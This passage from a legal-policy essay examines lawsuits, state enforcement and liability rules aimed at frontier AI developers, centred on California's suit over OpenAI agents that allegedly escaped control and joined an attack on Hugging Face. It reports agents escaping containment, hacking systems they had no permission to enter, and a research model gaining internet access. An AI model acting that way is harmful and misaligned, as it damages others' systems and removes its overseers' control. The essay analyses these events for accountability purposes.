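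California makes two main legal arguments. The first is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a court can order a company to remove. The second is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The second may be easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's assurances with its conduct without deciding who is legally responsible for what an agent does.

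In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case brought by ten cities and counties over lead paint in homes. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. Neither case is much like a failed test. OpenAI may argue that its agents harmed particular organisations rather than the community as a whole, so the number of incidents matters.

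California also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | About 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each action the agents took against Hugging Face | About 17,600 | $44 million |
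| Each user OpenAI misled, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The top figure is more plausible than it may seem, because courts have counted misleading messages one by one. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh. A judge could also set OpenAI's penalty below $2,500 per violation, depending on how serious the judge thought its conduct was.

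The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices alleged in its suit (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those profits will be hard to calculate because the test earned OpenAI nothing directly, and Bonta would have to show how much of the company's later income came from testing faster or more cheaply than was safe.

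### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, which includes safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models. By mid-October, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to Euronews. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

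The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, but its power to do so began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. The act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release, so the rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed. GPT-5.6 Sol could be a better basis for a case, if the Commission can show what that model contributed.

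| Who | Legal basis | What it could obtain from OpenAI | What it could not obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, which has not sued | Federal and California computer-access laws | Compensation, an injunction and, in California, legal fees; extra damages if OpenAI acted with malice, oppression or fraud | Civil penalties |
| LASST | Unfair Competition Law | An injunction | Damages |
| California | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | An injunction, removal of the danger, penalties and profits | Damages for Hugging Face's own losses |
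| European Commission | AI Act | Information, changes to models and fines | Compensation for victims |

California can obtain most of the remedies that would deter OpenAI from careless testing, and can probably force it to hand over the traces in discovery. The state can't easily recover money for the organisations that paid for the cleanup, so a company with a large loss still has a reason to sue. But the public gets some protection even if nobody does.

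### When the AI acted alone

Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one argument that OpenAI might have made in California. In a civil suit over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking of cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

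If a company's agent deletes a customer's files, the company can't defend itself by pointing out that no employee told the agent to do it. But the law expressly preserves the company's right to argue that the files were already corrupt, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the customer was partly at fault for giving the agent too much access. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

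The law also doesn't create a new right to sue, and a plaintiff must still prove everything the underlying law requires. California's computer-access law covers people who "knowingly" enter a computer without permission. LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers knew what was happening or deliberately avoided finding out. A court could accept the second claim without deciding whether a program can know anything. Accepting the first would extend the law much further, because a company would be responsible for what its software knew even if no human did.

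Foreseeability will probably be the other main dispute, since Assembly Bill 316 leaves that defence open. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The escapes OpenAI noticed in late May help his case more than those general warnings, because they happened in its own tests only weeks before the attack.

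Under Assembly Bill 316, a victim can sue either the developer of an AI system or the company using it, and neither can argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law doesn't cover contracts between the two, so the developer can still use a liability cap to leave most of the cost with its customer. This gap made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

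### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI called LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit". Its spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to California by saying the state appeared to be singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

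Other developers have lost control of agents, as Anthropic's disclosure shows, but that is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats without working radios liable, although few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That reasoning matters most where a few companies set the custom and none of them will challenge another's standards in court.

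Pusateri's complaint is stronger as a point about incentives. Part of California's case rests on the 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to Bonta's office. If the state sues only the companies that count and report their failures, other developers may look less carefully for theirs. Bonta, whose own complaint is that OpenAI disclosed too little, could reduce this problem by asking every large developer the same questions or by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for lower penalties.

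By early December, neither LASST's case nor California's had produced a publicly reported ruling. If California and OpenAI settle, the state could insist that OpenAI publish the traces, which would meet Delangue's first demand. But a settlement would not decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, or whether a company can "knowingly" break into a computer through an agent. LASST could still put both questions to a judge if the court accepts that the breach cost LASST money.

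## Enforcers that a truce between companies cannot bind

LASST and California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach because neither had anything to lose by offending it. The same is true of patent owners with no products, injured users, other states and some employees. But each can enforce only certain laws, and some bring claims that deserve to fail.

### Patent owners that sell nothing

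A non-practising entity has no products to countersue over, so in the truce model it sues over any claim worth more than the cost of bringing it. The White House reported in 2013 that such entities filed 62 per cent of American patent suits in 2012, up from 29 per cent in 2010. Part of that increase came from a 2011 law that stopped patent owners from suing many unrelated companies in one case, so the same disputes were counted as more suits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the share at about a fifth for 2007 to 2011.

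Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019), in *Patent Trolls: Evidence from Targeted Firms*, found that patent trolls tend to sue cash-rich companies, even when the cash came from a business unrelated to the patent. Frontier firms should therefore expect such suits whatever their rivals do.

Many of the claims are weak. Suppose a patent owner has a one in ten chance of winning $1 million, and the defence would cost $300,000. The claim's expected value in court is $100,000, but the defendant saves money on average by settling for anything less than $400,000. In *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), the FTC found this pattern among 22 companies that made money by asserting patents. Those that relied on lawsuits filed 96 per cent of the cases but earned only a fifth of the revenue. Most of their licences brought in less than $300,000, roughly the cost of the early stages of a defence. *Patent Quality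 and Settlement Among Repeat Patent Litigants* (Allison, Lemley and Walker, 2011) found that non-practising entities won only about 9 per cent of decided cases, in a sample of repeatedly asserted patents and a comparison group.

Bessen and Meurer estimated in 2014 that patent disputes with owners that make no products cost the accused companies $29 billion in 2011. Schwartz and Kesan replied that most of this was licence fees and settlements, which move money from one company to another and may be what an infringer owes. Both can be right, because plaintiffs who can't be sued back enforce more of the law but also lack one of the pressures that make other companies drop bad claims.

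A patent suit won't reveal whether a model is dangerous, so non-practising entities add little to the enforcement that matters most for the public. But outsiders could also buy and pursue other kinds of claims, if the owners can sell them. The food distributor Sysco accused its meat suppliers of fixing prices, and in 2023 it transferred its claims to an affiliate of Burford, a company that finances lawsuits. Judge Durkin let the affiliate take over the chicken case. A federal court in Minnesota refused to allow the same in the pork and beef cases, partly because a financier with no business in the industry might make settlement harder. Making settlement harder could be an advantage where rivals or trading partners settle too readily. A frontier firm that sold a claim against its landlord or main supplier might still face retaliation for the sale.

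### Injured users and customers

Individuals and groups of customers have brought most of the private suits against frontier firms. Here are the main suits of 2025 and 2026 that don't mainly concern the breach, with their state when last reported in 2026:

| Who sued | Defendants | Subject | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of teenagers | Character.AI and Google | Deaths and self-harm | Agreed to settle in January, on undisclosed terms |
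| Families and injured users | OpenAI | Suicides, delusions and other harm linked to ChatGPT | 33 suits coordinated in San Francisco |
| A mother and two children, for a proposed class | OpenAI | Collection of children's data | Filed in October |
| ChatGPT users, for a proposed class | Microsoft | Its exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI | Antitrust claim dismissed |
| AI users in Florida and California | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX | An alleged agreement to slow down AI development | Under way |
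| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Safety of ChatGPT, especially for minors | Request for a temporary injunction pending in mid-November |
| Eight other states | OpenAI | Misleading claims about safety | Filed in October |
| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Development of more capable models | No ruling by mid-November |

The first prominent case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that ruling in her case. This outcome fits Galanter's account of repeat defendants.

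Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, and many more suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four filed on 14 October 2026 with the help of Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that had already filed a dozen. A California judge handles many of these cases as one coordinated proceeding. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) put the number of cases at 33 on 1 December. Coordination lets the plaintiffs share documents and expert witnesses and split the cost of preparing them. If preparing the common evidence costs $6.6 million, a lone plaintiff with a $2 million claim can't afford it, but 33 plaintiffs pay $200,000 each.

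Some plaintiffs live abroad. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes the case of Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman, who allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for coming off her seizure medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a suit by a Canadian mother. All three families sued in California, where OpenAI is based.

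Proving that a chatbot caused a death is difficult. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the link to anyone else's carelessness. In the Raine case, OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The plaintiffs have an advantage that smokers lacked, because the conversations survive in writing. Habib's father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions. But transcripts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

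Contracts can also keep users out of court. Since a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, American companies can generally require consumers to take disputes to arbitration one by one, which rules out class actions. OpenAI's terms for American consumers contain such a clause. It may not bind a parent who never accepted the terms, and minors can often cancel their contracts. Microsoft failed to send the ChatGPT users' case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. This is perhaps because users accept OpenAI's terms and not Microsoft's. Arbitration can also be expensive for a company. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 individual demands, each of which required it to pay fees.

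The users' case against Microsoft challenged the arrangement that tied OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud, which the two companies themselves dealt with by rewriting their contract. The judge rejected the antitrust claim, so the case did not take the place of the suit that OpenAI never brought. Customers usually know less than the companies about what a contract contains, and they have to show that it harmed them.

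Outsiders don't always push toward safety, either. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users accuse four developers of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. All four are also defendants in the nonprofits' suit, which accuses them of going too fast. The users would have to prove an agreement, because antitrust law doesn't forbid companies from independently choosing caution. Still, the case will make developers' lawyers more nervous about joint safety measures. A truce between companies doesn't stop customers from suing over their cooperation, whether it is harmful or useful.

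### State attorneys general

A state attorney general doesn't have to show a personal injury and hasn't accepted anyone's terms of use. State law usually lets attorneys general demand documents before they sue, so they can start with less evidence than a private plaintiff needs.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, after Attorney General James Uthmeier widened an investigation to cover possible crimes, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes ten counts under which Uthmeier wants to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability would matter in a company with a rich chief executive, since a penalty that shareholders pay may not change what managers do.

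On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails set by a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Perry's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development* (2026) reports that Uthmeier argued OpenAI had admitted it couldn't regulate its own technology. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. But OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause began on 20 September, eight days before Florida's request, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

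Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. The states use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix point out that the complaints share long identical passages. Their main allegation is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, especially for children, when it knew otherwise. Like part of California's case over the breach, this relies on the company's own assurances. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some of them want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI shows that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

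When eight states sued OpenAI, it replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that its spokesman also wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The states estimate that ChatGPT has nearly half the American chatbot market, which makes OpenAI the obvious first target. California and Florida had also sued OpenAI by mid-November, bringing the total to ten states.

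Separate suits are hard for a defendant to settle all at once. If each of the nine states other than California had a one in five chance of winning and the results were independent, the chance of at least one win would be 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 per cent. The real chance is lower because the suits share much of their reasoning. The number of suits also matters to a state that wants to hold out for more than the others will accept.

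Meta's experience suggests how such cases may end. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to add protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, subject to court approval. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* that this ended a trial in Oakland and settled the claims of 48 states. New Mexico had already won its own trial, and Florida stayed out because Uthmeier's office thought the terms too weak. The settlement ended more claims than any private truce or settlement with one rival could have, but families and school districts could continue their suits.

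The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* reports an unusual condition under which Meta pays the full sum only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions. This gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. Meta also urged competitors to adopt the same measures, since otherwise it alone would make its products less absorbing. A state that settled with one AI developer could use a similar condition to reach the others.

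Attorneys general have limits too. Nobody can make them sue. They know most about the harms voters complain of, such as a chatbot's advice to a teenager, and little about a laboratory's security. They also work in politics. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, whereas 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The eight states filed three weeks before an election.

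### Nonprofits

The nonprofits' suit of 12 November goes furthest. The plaintiffs, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and the consumer group Public Citizen, want a judge in San Francisco to bar five developers from developing or deploying more capable systems. The order they seek would also stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

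Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI at least as capable as humans, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape control. Deploying systems that hack is the easiest to challenge, because computer-access law already forbids hacking. No statute forbids developing AI as capable as humans, so the plaintiffs have to persuade the judge that it is unfair or a public nuisance. California judges can also decline an Unfair Competition Law case that would require them to make complex economic policy, and freezing an industry would probably count as that.

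Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25 per cent risk that things go "really, really badly". Such statements make it hard for a company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. They don't prove that any particular model is dangerous, and executives may become less frank if lawyers collect their warnings.

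The nonprofits also have to show that they lost something. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), they argue that they diverted resources from planned work to deal with harms threatened by the companies' models. LASST makes this argument, and California's courts are more open to it than the federal courts. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone that an organisation can't gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose what the defendant does. A suit like this one therefore belongs in a state court, and not every state would hear it.

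Nonprofits are the least exposed of the outside enforcers. They can sue several developers at once, and over dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. But because they collect no damages, they depend on donors, and one well-funded case against five of the world's richest companies could use up their money for years.

### Whistleblowers and suits for the government

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' case against OpenAI draws on warnings from several whistleblowers. An employee who reports a danger usually risks their career and gains nothing, but a few American laws offer payment for information.

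The most important law here is the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War. A private person who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue in the government's name. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't. According to the Justice Department, settlements and judgments under the act came to more than $2.9 billion in fiscal 2024, of which about $2.4 billion came from whistleblowers' suits. In fiscal 2025, the total rose to a record of more than $6.8 billion, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits. Most of the money comes from health care, where the government is the largest customer.

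The False Claims Act can apply to insecure software. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with weak cybersecurity. A former employee started the case and received $1.9 million. The Justice Department contended that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. Few other laws let someone collect money for a danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

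In the same month, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer misled the government about how it secured a model, an employee could sue. If the developer had received $100 million and a court found that the government had lost half the value, the developer would owe three times that loss, or $150 million, plus penalties. The employee would get at least $22.5 million. But the act doesn't cover lies to the public, or risks that the developer never misdescribed to a federal customer.

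The government also keeps some control over whistleblower suits. Under a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, the government can usually have a whistleblower's case dismissed once it has joined the case, so an administration on good terms with a developer could end a suit. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida held that letting private people sue on the government's behalf is unconstitutional, and the losing side appealed.

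The Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of large penalties and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2011. It matters more for frontier AI now that SpaceX and Anthropic are public companies.

### How concentration can help a plaintiff

Concentration can also help outsiders enforce the law, for example by leaving defendants better able to pay damages. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company unable to pay for the harm it might do takes too little care.

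Suppose that $30 million of precautions would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 to 1 per cent. The precautions are worth taking because they prevent $100 million of damage on average. But a company with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the precautions save it only $10 million on average. If a company must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was, it needs at least $3 billion before the precautions are worth their cost. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing, so taking them removes the whole 2 per cent risk of losing its assets. They are then worth their cost to a company with at least $1.5 billion. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal for a start-up but little for a company as large as Google.

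Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, so it could pay ordinary damages. But market value isn't cash, and it would fall after a serious accident. No company is large enough to pay for the worst accidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's warning to investors that all insurers combined might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Concentration also helps a victim who can't tell which company caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and nobody could say which company's pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe damages in proportion to its share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

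In an industry of 200 equal companies, a plaintiff would have to sue 180 of them to cover 90 per cent of the market. With four developers holding 40, 30, 15 and 10 per cent, suing all four covers 95 per cent. Under a rule that makes each defendant liable in proportion to its market share, someone who lost $2 million to a scammer's cloned voice could recover $1.9 million without knowing which model had produced it. The rule also weakens any truce, since a developer can escape liability by proving that someone else was at fault.

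But the rule in *Sindell* worked because DES was the same drug whoever made it. AI models differ in their safeguards, so a careful developer would pay for a careless one's failures. Most courts have refused to extend the rule to products that vary. The scammer may also have used a free model from a developer whom no American court can reach. Concentration helps plaintiffs more by making defendants rich and easy to identify than by letting courts divide damages among them. It also hurts plaintiffs, because a company with a trillion dollars can pay for a longer defence than any tobacco company could.

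### Rules that would help outsiders

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for harm from the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI, so a developer would pay even if it had been careful. American courts already apply this rule to activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Training a frontier model arguably meets both conditions, though using a chatbot is now as common as driving.

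Strict liability would be especially useful in a concentrated industry. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show what a careful developer would have done, and the people who know work for the defendant or its rivals. Rivals with similar practices don't want to testify that those practices are careless. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't need their testimony. But strict liability also makes developers pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, which may discourage useful products.

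Weil's second proposal is that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases when the same kind of failure could cause a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Suppose careless testing creates a one in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, of which the developer could pay $1 trillion. The expected cost to society of the other $9 trillion is $90 million. If the same carelessness has a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor incident, the punitive damages in that incident should be $900 million, which is $90 million divided by 0.1. This is the *h*/*p* formula from the economics of enforcement, applied to the minor incident instead of the disaster.

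Under such a rule, a company with $4 million of cleanup costs would have a strong reason to sue, and so would its lawyers. But the Supreme Court has ruled that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them to about $36 million here, or 4 per cent of what the formula requires. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a small change in that estimate would move the award by hundreds of millions of dollars. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting a civil penalty, payable mostly to the state, for defined kinds of near miss.

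Heavy damages for near misses might discourage companies from looking for them. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintended violation to a NASA-run system have usually avoided an FAA penalty. A penalty for near misses would need a similar reduction for developers that disclose them quickly.

Compulsory insurance would give a small developer some of the incentives of a large one. In the earlier example, an insurer covering the whole $10 billion would charge about $200 million without the precautions and $100 million with them, so even the company with $1 billion would spend the $30 million. This works only if the insurer checks that the precautions are taken. Trout notes that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business, or help customers comply only on paper and hide information. He would therefore require cover only for catastrophes and would not let a developer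 satisfy the rule with an insurer that it owns alone. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can do for AI what they largely failed to do for computer security.

A variant used in nuclear power gives each company a financial stake in its competitors' safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every other reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed something similar for frontier firms in 2025. If one firm's carelessness added a 1 per cent chance of $100 billion in damages that it couldn't pay, and four other firms had to share the bill equally, each would face an expected cost of $250 million. That might not be enough to make Anthropic sue the company that rents computing capacity to it, but it would be enough to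 make Anthropic warn a regulator.

Other proposals would make private deals easier to see. Congress could require frontier firms to file settlements, cross-licences and covenants not to sue with the FTC and state attorneys general, as drug companies file theirs. Filing would cost little, and the agencies would learn, for example, whether Apple's settlement with Musk's companies contains a promise to stay silent. But filing can't reveal unwritten truces, which some firms might switch to, and it achieves little if the agencies don't act on what they read.

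Requiring court approval would be a stronger measure. American law already requires it for class settlements, and in the Anthropic book case Judge Alsup sent the lawyers back for more detail before he gave preliminary approval. But in a settlement between two firms, both sides want approval and nobody argues against it. A judge who rejects a government settlement can also be overruled. In 1995, a judge refused to approve the Justice Department's first antitrust settlement with Microsoft, and an appeals court reversed his decision and took him off the case. The requirement also wouldn't cover claims that never became lawsuits.

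Bans on contracts that stop people from reporting to regulators seem to do the most good for the burden they impose. California's SB 53 already forbids such contracts for employees who manage the most serious risks. Extending the ban to suppliers, customers and rivals would burden only companies with something to hide. The ban would have to cover conditional payments as well as promises, because Qualcomm punished Apple for talking to a regulator by withholding payments. It wouldn't remove a dependent company's fear of volunteering information, but it would take away one of the stronger company's ways to buy silence.

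### Objections to relying on outsiders

Letting more plaintiffs sue will bring more bad suits as well as good ones. Before 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. A law firm used it against thousands of small businesses, many of them garages, over minor violations and asked for quick settlements. Frontier firms can defend themselves better than a garage can, but a rule written for them may also reach smaller developers. Revenue thresholds like those in the California and New York safety acts would reduce that problem, as would making the loser pay when a claim is frivolous.

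The political objection is more serious, since an attorney general can use a weak case to win votes or to punish a company for its politics. The suits against OpenAI give this worry some support, because the October group was so partisan and acted so close to the election. But California's Democratic attorney general sued the same company a month later on overlapping grounds. A judge must still find a violation, and a defendant can appeal. Criminal investigations deserve more caution, because they can damage a company for years without reaching a judge.

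Nine state courts could also issue nine different orders on how ChatGPT should treat minors, and a model can't easily behave differently in Idaho and Iowa. Developers cite this problem when they argue for federal pre-emption, under which federal law would displace state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't displace a state law by order. Swenson reported in November 2026 that Congress had still not regulated AI.

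If Congress does act, the outsiders' ability to enforce the law will depend on whether it displaces only the states' AI acts or also their general laws on injury and deception, on which nearly all the suits in the table rely. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law to the family of a worker contaminated with plutonium. Congress can write a federal AI law that preserves state-law claims for injury and deception, or one that removes them without replacing them.
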